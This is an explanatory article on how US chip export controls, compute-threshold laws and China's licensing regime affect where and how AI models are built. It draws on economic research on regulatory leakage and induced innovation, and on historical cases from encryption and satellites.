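# How restrictions on AI development change where and how models are built

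## Chip export controls, compute thresholds and licensing

Since 2022, governments have begun to restrict AI development, partly for national security and partly out of worry about the most capable models. The United States limits which countries and companies can buy advanced AI chips. The European Union and several US states place legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. China requires companies to clear their chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public. Developers respond by training in another country, finding ways to use less computation, buying different chips, or changing what they publish. Economists, security officials and the companies themselves disagree about how far these adjustments undo a restriction, and whether the adjustments leave its target weaker or stronger in the end. Nearly all the evidence comes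 from after October 2022, when the United States introduced its first broad chip controls.

### How developers build and run models

A modern AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Before training, its output is meaningless. During training, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images or other data and scores its output, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the scores over weeks or months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the finished weights as valuable intellectual property, because a rival can often find the design and supporting code in publications or reverse-engineer them, but must pay for the training again to produce new weights.

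Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Each answer takes almost no computation compared with training, but a popular service gives so many answers that inference also requires large numbers of chips. A chip shortage therefore makes it harder for a company both to build models and to serve customers.

Compute means the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A good data-centre chip of recent years performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 3,000 years, while 10,000 chips running continuously at full speed would finish in under four months. A few chips are enough for much research, but a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, needs a large cluster.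 This is why governments are interested in chips sold by the thousand.

Anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Publishing the weights is hard to undo, since anyone with a copy can pass it on, train it further or remove its safeguards.

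### What each restriction attaches to

An export control forbids the sale of a good or technology to certain buyers or countries, or requires the seller to get a licence first. Controls on chips restrict an input to AI development, so they take effect before a model exists. They apply equally to buyers who want to recommend videos and buyers who want to design weapons, unless officials write in an exception. US export law also covers chips that foreign plants make with American technology, software or tools. These include most of the best AI chips, such as those made in Taiwan for Nvidia, the leading designer.

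Under a training-compute threshold, anyone may buy the chips, and legal duties begin only when a training run passes a stated number of FLOP. This appeals to regulators because developers fix a compute budget before they start, so both sides can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, based on evidence that more compute gives better results when the model's architecture stays the same. But architectures and training methods change. As developers learn to get more out of each FLOP, a model below the threshold can match one that was above it a year or two earlier. The bureau itself left open the possibility of using better measures.

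Five laws and orders have made most use of this device:

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.
- US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, along with the results of safety tests.
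- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 also starts at 10^26 and obliges large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers of models above the same line.
- Illinois has followed with a frontier-model law of its own that also turns on training compute.

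These five add paperwork, testing and legal exposure once a model is big enough, but none of them stops a developer from training or releasing one.

A licensing regime requires a developer to get official approval before training, releasing or offering a model. China has the main working example. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. No US law yet requires approval before release, though bills before Congress would introduce this requirement for frontier models.

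Export controls, compute thresholds and licensing overlap in practice. An export licence is also a form of permission, and in 2025 the US government briefly required a licence to export the weights of models trained above a compute threshold. But how a developer can respond to a rule depends largely on what the rule restricts. A company that cannot buy a chip can look for a different one or use someone else's chips abroad. Neither option helps a company facing a compute threshold, but it has reason to train a smaller model or dispute how the regulator counts FLOPs. Under a licensing regime, the simplest response may be to launch in another country first.

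### US chip rules from 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, issued its first broad controls on AI chips. The controls required exporters to get a licence to send China certain advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and some of the machines used to make such chips. The stated purpose was military. Officials feared that China would use the chips to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and run mass surveillance, and they treated AI models as a means to all of these.

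The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the controls without the long notice that industry wanted. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and acquire key chipmaking equipment. The same document records a constituent's concern, passed on by a member of Congress, that other suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American firms. That concern has since become one of the main objections to the policy.

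The bureau's October 2023 rule redefined which chips counted as advanced and extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It also required a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were delivered. More than 20 countries were under such an embargo, including Iran, Libya and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Officials applied a "presumption of denial" to applications for these destinations, refusing them unless the applicant gave a good reason to do otherwise. For most other destinations, they presumed approval.

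The headquarters requirement, which controls Chinese companies' overseas purchases, took effect on 17 November 2023, although that date does not establish how it was enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security still found it necessary to restate the requirement about two and a half years later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

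In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened some export controls and tightened others. In October it created a faster way for approved data centres to obtain chips in countries where exports needed a licence, provided the centres met security conditions. In December, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, as well as more types of chipmaking machine and some of the software for making or designing chips. The rule was aimed more at China's ability to make substitute chips than at finished chips.

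### The AI Diffusion Rule

Earlier controls had applied to China and other countries that Washington regarded as a risk. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. The bureau gave two main reasons in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to press reports it found credible, and anyone who stole a model's weights could instantly copy them to any country.

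The rule sorted the world into three groups.

| Destination | Advanced chips | Closed weights of models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Companies based there could generally buy without a licence, once they had certified compliance | No licence for companies based there that met security conditions |
| Most other countries, such as India, Brazil and Poland | Licence required; approval presumed up to a national cap | Denial presumed, except for facilities of companies based in the first group |
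| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Denial presumed, as before | Denial presumed |

The bureau expressed the caps in "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million points from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, scores a little under 16,000, so the cap was roughly 50,000 H100s per country. A country whose government gave Washington suitable security assurances could receive up to twice as many. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer needed no licence.

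Each company that passed a security review could build larger clusters, with the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in any one middle-group country at the start of 2025 and about 320,000 by 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep such clusters about twelve months behind the size it expected frontier training to need. A middle-group country could therefore have built good models but would have struggled to build the best ones.

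The rule would also have set quotas for where American and allied cloud companies put their AI computing power, whereas most export controls affect an industry's geography only indirectly. To hold a worldwide authorisation, a company from the first group would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power inside that group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A US company would also have had to keep half in the United States.

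The control on weights was also new. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those trained abroad by foreign developers on chips made with US technology. It did not restrict the use of models over the internet, so a customer in India could still query an American model whose weights stayed on an American server.

Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau knew of none above 10^26 operations at the time, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and thought that the benefit to researchers and small companies outweighed the risk for now. A company could train published weights further without falling under the control, so long as the additional training stayed within 25% of the original compute or 2×10^25 operations, whichever was higher. The bureau also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody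 would have reason to steal it. If a developer in any country, including China, had published a stronger open-weight model, the US control would have stopped covering closed models less capable than that one.

None of this came into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) records that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it and that the department promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and US allies before the withdrawal, and uncertainty afterwards about which parts of the rule still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed most of the rule, including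 the control on weights, in November 2026, and stated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced it. The country caps therefore cannot explain anything that happened to AI development after May 2025. At most, some companies may have changed their plans in the four months when they expected the caps to apply.

### The H20, the H200 and the position in December 2026

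The dispute then narrowed to two Nvidia products. One was the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence to sell even this chip. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025), officials were concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

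The policy lasted about three months. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reports that the administration assured Nvidia in the summer that it could resume shipments. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Nvidia said that the government had begun reviewing licences in late July and that some Chinese customers now had them, but that the company had shipped nothing under those licences. The government also wanted a share of the revenue, and an analyst quoted that month in Venema's *Nvidia Earnings* (2025) was already asking how giving Washington 15% would affect the business.

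In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips would pass through the United States, where the government would collect a 25% tariff. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

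Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of the company's shipments of it for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The change applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in a third country still faced a presumption of denial, so the formal policy was stricter on Chinese companies abroad than at home.

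Six months later, hardly any H200s had arrived in China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". Part of the reason was that Beijing did not allow deliveries until August, and then only in limited numbers and case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them.

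Simple before-and-after comparisons are risky for these two years. The written US rule changed on one date, shipments changed on others, and for part of 2026 China's limit may have been the tighter one. A study that codes 2026 as a year of relaxed controls will get the supply of chips wrong.

As of early December 2026, the United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China or to a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere. Officials review applications for chips up to the level of the H200 case by case when the user is in China, and presume denial for anything faster. Since 19 November, the requirement has also covered sales to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and sales to five more countries where officials see a high risk of diversion. The United States has no licence requirement specifically for the weights of advanced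 models.

### First-order and second-order effects

The first-order effect of a restriction is the compute its target loses before anyone adjusts. A second-order effect is how developers respond. They may regain some of the compute or learn to manage without it, and adjusting can also take more resources than they expected.

Nvidia became subject to a licence requirement for its H20 chip on 9 April 2025. For the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion and a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supply commitments it could no longer use. It is hard to dispute that the requirement caused the charge, since it applied to a single product from a specific date. How much it affected China is less certain. The charge measures Nvidia's loss, and Chinese developers lost less than the undelivered chips would suggest if they had chips in stock or could buy alternatives.

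Some Chinese companies bought controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad, which the Bureau of Industry and Security cited when it proposed worldwide licences. It is harder to establish how much the controls caused this second-order effect, because a large Chinese internet company has customers in Southeast Asia and would run some data centres there under any rules, if only to keep its services fast. Only the purchases beyond what it would have bought there anyway are a response to the controls, and nobody can directly observe what it would have bought.

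## What economics predicts when a place or an input is restricted

Environmental economists have long had to work out what companies would have done without regulation. Since the 1970s, rich countries have made it more expensive to pollute, and their imports of manufactured goods have grown. Some of that growth is a response to the rules, and the rest would have happened anyway. Economists' methods for separating the two, and the mistakes they made, carry over fairly directly to AI.

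### Relocation and the pollution haven effect

The pollution haven effect is the tendency of stricter environmental rules in one country to shift some polluting production to others. The pollution haven hypothesis is a bolder claim that freer trade concentrates dirty industries in countries with weak rules. Economists have mostly found the effect, but no clear evidence for the hypothesis. Ore deposits, skilled workers and capital also influence where a factory goes, and often matter more than the rules.

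Early studies often failed to detect the effect of pollution rules on trade. Levinson and Taylor (2006), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, explain why, using US trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. A simple comparison of industries shows the opposite of the expected pattern, with the United States importing dirty goods from Canada, which had fairly strict rules, and clean goods from Mexico, which presumably had lax ones. This is probably because Canada has natural resources and Mexico has cheap labour. Following each industry over time removes the influence of such fixed advantages, and this method showed that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution costs rose most.

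A subtler bias comes from measuring regulation by what an industry spends on cutting pollution as a share of the value it adds. If the dirtiest factories leave the country, the ones that stay spend less on average, so the industry appears lightly regulated just as its imports rise. Similarly, if Chinese companies moved their most compute-intensive projects abroad, the projects left in China would seem to be coping well with chip scarcity.

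To get around this, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's pollution costs from conditions in the states where it had its factories in 1977, such as local incomes and the pollution that other industries emitted there. These conditions affect how strictly a state regulates pollution but should not directly affect the industry's foreign trade. For the average industry, pollution costs rose by 0.64 percentage points of value added. They estimated that this raised annual net imports by $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, roughly a tenth of the growth in two-way trade, which was $154 million with Mexico and $601 million with Canada. The effect had the same direction in every variant they tried, but its size is less certain because their predictors failed a standard statistical test of whether they were all valid.

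A tenth is a small share, but pollution control cost only 1.2% of value added on average. In the twenty industries where that cost rose most, by an average of 2.7 percentage points, regulation added $302 million to net imports from Canada even by the method that gives the lower estimates, while two-way trade grew by $595 million. A company that cannot buy chips at all may face a far higher cost, so the small average effect is a poor guide to the effect of a chip ban.

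Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, studied relocation within the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, polluting factories faced much stricter rules in counties where air pollution exceeded federal limits than in other counties. Greenstone combined the county designations with 1.75 million factory records from 1967 to 1987. Clean factories in the same counties were not subject to the rules, so he used them to control for local recessions and other shocks that affected all factories there. He estimated that between 1972 and 1987, counties over the limits lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to counties within them (95% confidence interval: 118,000 to 1.07 million). That loss equals 3.4% of US manufacturing employment.

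Greenstone's figure measures job losses in restricted counties relative to cleaner ones, so a job that moves from one to the other counts twice. If two counties have 100 jobs each and ten jobs move from one to the other, the gap between them becomes twenty, although no jobs disappeared. Greenstone noted that if all the lost activity had gone to cleaner counties, his figure would be twice the true local loss and the country would have lost no jobs to foreign competitors. He doubted that relocation within the country explained everything, since steelworks and paper mills are expensive to move and a clean county could break the limits later. But he could not tell from his data whether the missing jobs had gone to another county or abroad.

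More recent work dates the job losses later. Greenstone used pollution monitors to infer which counties were over the limits in the early years. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, used the government's official designations, which until 1978 covered whole groups of neighbouring counties. They found no significant effect on employment in polluting industries between 1969 and 1976, and a relative loss of about 500,000 jobs between 1978 and 1988. In 1972 the government had designated about two thirds of all counties as over the limit for airborne particles, compared with 433 of roughly 3,100 in 1978, so a factory owner had fewer lightly regulated places to go in 1972. The rules on new factories also became stricter at about the same time as the designations changed, so Cropper and colleagues could not attribute the job losses after 1978 to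 the change in designations alone.

### The leakage rate, and where a rule applies

The leakage rate is the share of a restricted activity that reappears where the restriction does not apply. Suppose a rule cuts 100 units at home and activity abroad rises by 40 units. If the rule caused the whole increase, the leakage rate is 40% and the world total falls by 60. If companies would have added 15 of those 40 units abroad anyway, the rule displaced only 25 and the leakage rate is 25%.

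The leakage rate for AI also depends on who ends up using the chips and what the policy is meant to achieve. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia instead of Shanghai, the US government would count that computing as leakage. If a Malaysian company buys the same chips for its own models, China has still lost them, but a regulator worried about powerful models in general might see no improvement.

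How much activity a rule pushes elsewhere depends heavily on whether it applies to making a product or selling it. If a country sets a clean-air rule for steelworks, a steelmaker can escape it by moving abroad and still sell to the same customers. A carmaker can't escape California's exhaust standard for new cars by moving its factory, because the standard applies to every new car sold there, whether it was built in Japan or Detroit. The carmaker can make all its cars comply, make a separate compliant model for California, or stop selling there.

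The EU AI Act works largely like the exhaust standard. It applies to developers that put models on the European market, wherever they are based, so a company that moves its training from Paris to Texas has the same duties if it still offers its models in Europe. The company might launch late in Europe or stay out, which would affect where people can use the model without necessarily changing where it is built.

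Chip controls are closer to the clean-air rule. A Chinese developer that cannot bring chips into China can train in another country and bring the finished model home, since the US rules do not restrict where it offers the model. In 2023 the United States began to apply controls more widely based on where a buyer has its headquarters, which removes some of the advantage of building abroad. The November 2026 extension of the controls to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies removes more of it.

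### Induced innovation

Companies can also stay where they are and learn to use less of whatever is scarce. Hicks gave the classic statement of this idea in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*. He argued that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. He thought this explained why so many inventions seemed to save labour, because capital had been growing faster than the workforce and had made labour relatively expensive.

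Hicks thought producers could respond to a change in relative prices in three ways, all of which have counterparts in AI. They can switch to goods that need less of the expensive input, as when a developer short of chips makes small specialised models. They can adopt known methods that were not profitable before, such as spending months of engineers' time rewriting low-level code to get more out of each chip. Or they can search for methods nobody has found yet. Only this last response is induced innovation. A developer that applies a published technique its rivals had not bothered to use becomes more efficient without inventing anything, and the stock of such techniques is limited.

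The same logic applies to a ban, although a ban sets no price. A ban raises the value of an additional chip to a company that cannot get one, and economists call this value the chip's shadow price.

Scarcity does not always push research in this direction. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates two forces. The price effect encourages inventions for scarce inputs because each unit is worth more, while the market size effect encourages inventions for abundant inputs because they can be used on more units. In AI, for example, a technique that saves a tenth of a company's compute is worth more per chip when chips are scarce, but a company with a million chips can apply it to all of them.

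Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the standard version of Acemoglu's model, the ratio of technology that makes one input more productive to technology that does the same for the other is proportional to the ratio of their supplies, raised to the power σ − 1. Suppose the supply of compute relative to researchers falls to a quarter of its previous level. If σ is 0.5, so that researchers are a poor replacement for chips, technology for getting more from each chip doubles relative to technology for making researchers more productive, because (1/4)^−0.5 = 2. If σ is 2, it falls to a quarter of its previous relative level, because (1/4)^1 = 1/4. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel out.

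A shortage can change the total amount of research as well as its direction. In Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), scarce labour speeds up technical progress if technology strongly replaces labour and slows it if technology strongly complements labour. AI developers need chips to test new training methods, so a chip shortage could give them a reason to use fewer chips but prevent them from running enough experiments to learn how.

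The best long-run measurements of induced innovation come from energy. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether higher energy prices led inventors to work on alternative energy sources and ways of saving energy. He measured energy patents as a share of all patents, so that a general rise in patenting would not be mistaken for a response to energy prices, and used citations to estimate how useful the existing knowledge in each field was to later inventors. He found a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased patenting in these fields by about 3.5%. More than half of the effect came within five years. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar effect in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries produced 3.4% more green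 inventions.

These effects are fairly small. Even a fourfold price increase, far beyond what these estimates can safely support, would raise patenting by only about 63% at Popp's elasticity. The response can also fade. In an earlier draft of the study, Popp (1999) observed that patenting in most of the energy fields peaked in the late 1970s, although prices kept rising until 1981. He read this as a sign of diminishing returns, with each discovery making the next one harder. Patents are a crude measure for AI, where companies publish many methods freely and keep others secret. AI researchers probably respond to scarcity in less than five years, because they can test an idea much faster than engineers can redesign a power plant. There is less reason to think they would avoid diminishing returns.

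### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that a well-designed environmental rule could make companies more competitive. Economists now distinguish two versions of this claim, known as the Porter hypothesis. In the weak form, regulation causes some innovation. In the strong form, the innovation is worth more to the company than the cost of complying, so the rule leaves the company better off.

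The weak form requires little more than Hicks's mechanism. The strong form also requires that companies have been overlooking profitable improvements. Sceptics ask why a profit-seeking company would need a regulator to point these out. Supporters reply that managers have limited attention, and that a rule can force them to look at waste they had been ignoring.

The evidence favours the weak form, but only partly supports it. In *Lessons From Patents*, Popp (2003) describes a study of US industries by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, in which a 10% rise in spending on pollution control was associated with about 1.5% more spending on research and development, but no detectable increase in patents. Some studies found that heavily regulated industries exported more, which supporters of the strong form took as confirmation. Levinson and Taylor argue that these results came from the biases they identified.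 After correcting for those biases, they found that higher pollution control costs were associated with higher net imports.

An unusually efficient Chinese model could therefore support the weak form while providing little evidence for the strong one. Showing that chip controls had strengthened China would require comparing what its developers achieved with what they would have achieved with all the chips they wanted.

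### How long a compute cut delays a developer

A developer whose compute is restricted can still reach a given result later, once better methods have reduced the compute it requires. If the compute required halves every 8 months, a developer cut to a quarter of its compute must wait two halvings, or 16 months. More generally, if the restriction divides compute by k and the halving time is h months, the delay is h × log₂(k) months.

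If scarcity makes the developer's researchers more inventive and the halving time falls to 6 months, this induced innovation cuts the delay by a quarter, to 12 months.

Catching an unrestricted rival takes much longer, because the rival is improving too. Suppose the rival keeps four times the compute and its methods still double in efficiency every 8 months, while the restricted developer's double every 6. The restricted developer catches up when its methods are four times as efficient as the rival's. This takes t months, where t/6 − t/8 = 2, so t is 48. By then the rival has improved its methods 64-fold and the restricted developer 256-fold. If the restricted developer would have followed the same path as the rival with its full supply of chips, the strong Porter hypothesis holds only after those four years.

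| Halving time under scarcity | Delay in reaching a fixed result | Time to catch a rival on the 8-month path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 20 months | Never |
| 8 months | 16 months | Never |
| 7 months | 14 months | 112 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

The 10-month row shows the case where a lack of chips for experiments slows research. Changing the halving time from 7 months to 6 changes the catch-up time by more than five years. Any prediction of when a restricted country will catch up therefore depends heavily on a number that researchers can estimate only roughly.

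The calculation also assumes that both developers' compute stays constant after the cut. If the rival's compute doubled every year while the restricted developer's stayed flat, the rival would pull further ahead even if the restricted developer were on the 6-month path. Another assumption is that the developers share no methods. If the rival adopted the restricted developer's improvements, both would be on the 6-month path and the restricted developer would stay 12 months behind permanently. If the restricted developer could copy the rival's methods and keep its own methods secret, it would catch up sooner. The calculation ignores stockpiles, which postpone the cut, and diminishing returns, which would lengthen the halving time as the easier improvements ran out.

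### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has restricted exports of a fast-moving commercial technology before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Netscape offered Americans a version of its leading web browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations.

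Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and many did. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Some American companies also shifted work abroad. RSA Data Security, for example, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 to sell strong encryption that Australian programmers had written. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of the limits and let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review.

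The count shows that foreign buyers had alternatives, but not how many of the 805 products existed because of the controls, since British and German companies would have sold some encryption anyway. It also doesn't measure sales.

Encryption is a misleading model for chip controls because chips are much harder to reproduce. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics and copy it at almost no cost. To replace a leading AI chip, a country needs advanced factories, machines that only a few companies can make, and years of practice in making usable chips. The comparison works better for training methods and open weights, which also spread by copying.

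### Satellites after 1999

Satellites are a closer comparison to chips because they are physical goods that few companies can make. After two American companies gave China technical help following failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's list of controlled munitions, effective March 1999. Exporters then needed the department's approval even to sell to close allies, and foreign satellites with controlled American parts needed it too.

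The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing a satellite that it marketed as free of controlled American parts. Buyers could launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket, as the operator of Chinasat 6B did in 2007. Ryan Zelnio's *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006) puts the average American share of the commercial satellite market at 83% before the change and 50% after it.

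The rule probably did not cause all of that fall. Orders for commercial satellites dropped after the telecoms crash of 2000, European manufacturers were already improving, and the market was so small that a handful of contracts could shift market shares by several percentage points. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department, American space companies attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to export controls, or about $590 million a year. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to overstate their losses, though they would also have missed customers who never asked for a quote. Congress allowed the government to reverse the change in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's lighter controls in 2014, with sales to China still prohibited.

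European companies could replace American satellites quickly because they already built good ones. When US chip controls began in 2022, China had no supplier that could match Nvidia in both quality and volume, and the Netherlands and Japan soon restricted exports of some of the machines China would need to make comparable chips. The satellite rule also burdened sales to allies, who could afford to buy from European manufacturers instead, whereas US chip controls have mostly not affected allied buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made the two cases more alike by requiring licences for chip exports worldwide.

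## The case that restrictions slow their targets despite leakage

Supporters of US chip controls generally accept that Chinese companies have found ways around them, but argue that the controls still slow Chinese developers by leaving them with fewer and worse chips than they would otherwise have. Much of the argument dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek, an AI lab owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released models roughly as good as the best American ones of mid-2024 and reported a training cost of only $5.6 million for one of them. Nvidia's market value fell by more than $600 billion in a day, and some commentators concluded that the controls had backfired.

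Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied in a short RAND commentary, *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Gregory Allen made the case at greater length in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### Efficiency multiplies compute

How much a developer can do depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose two developers use the same methods and one has seven times as many chips. If a new method halves the compute needed for each result, both can do twice as much, but the one with more chips can still do seven times as much as the other. DeepSeek described nearly all of its methods in its papers, so American companies could apply them to much larger clusters. Allen therefore thought the methods might help American companies more than Chinese ones.

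The savings also fitted a trend that began long before the controls. Lin and Heim estimate that over the previous 12 years, the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, a 262,000-fold reduction in total. Despite these savings, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced after DeepSeek's release that they would spend nearly 50% more on AI chips and data centres in 2025 than in 2024.

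If the ratio between two developers' compute stays constant, so does the lag in time between them. Allen cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, that better methods triple what developers can do each year and growing computing resources multiply it by another 4.6, for a combined factor of 13.8. A developer with a seventh of its rival's compute, improving at the same rates, would reach the rival's present level in about nine months, because 13.8^0.74 is roughly 7. The lag would be closer to twelve months if computing resources grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports for the largest AI supercomputers.

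### Leaks and late rules

Supporters blame many of the leaks on specific mistakes that the government can correct. The October 2022 rule set limits on a chip's processing power and on the speed of its connections to other chips. Government sources told Allen that officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had thought Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied. But Nvidia could slow the connections on finished A100 chips by blowing tiny fuses in them, without reducing their processing power. It sold these chips to China as the A800, and later sold a lightly re-engineered H100 as the H800.

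Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not block the two chips until October 2023. Over roughly that period, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China, though this includes some chips that few companies used for AI. DeepSeek reported training its $5.6 million model on H800s. Lin and Heim argue that if the rule had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. They also criticise the five-month gap between the first reports of a ban on high-bandwidth memory and the ban itself, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile.

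The claim that faster, better rulemaking would reduce leakage is more convincing for badly chosen chip thresholds than for smuggling. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still legally buy nearly equivalent chips. Closing that legal route made smuggling more profitable, and by early 2024 it was well under way. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Allen himself calls large-scale smuggling exceedingly difficult to prevent and thinks the controls can at best slow China's efforts.

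### Fewer experiments and fewer customers

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run, about 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, and not the hundreds of experiments that came before. Lin and Heim compare these experiments to chemistry, where researchers try many mixtures before they settle on a formula. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Lin and Heim also argue that if scarcity produced better ideas, start-ups with little compute would lead the industry. But companies that are already ahead find it easier to raise money for chips, which weakens this last point.

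A chip shortage also limits how many people a developer can serve. DeepSeek suffered widespread outages after its app became popular in January 2025, and for a time it stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had run out of computing capacity. DeepSeek's R1 was also one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer and do better when they have more compute for those steps. Developers use the answers of such models to train new ones, so a shortage of chips for inference can slow training as well.

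Compute may become more valuable as AI systems do more of the research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, October 2026) put the US advantage in AI compute at nine to one and argued that it would increasingly turn into an advantage in speed and manpower, since a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and more experiments at once. It would then be harder for a country to make up for scarce chips with plentiful engineers. Parrack also considers how the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

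### What a few months are worth

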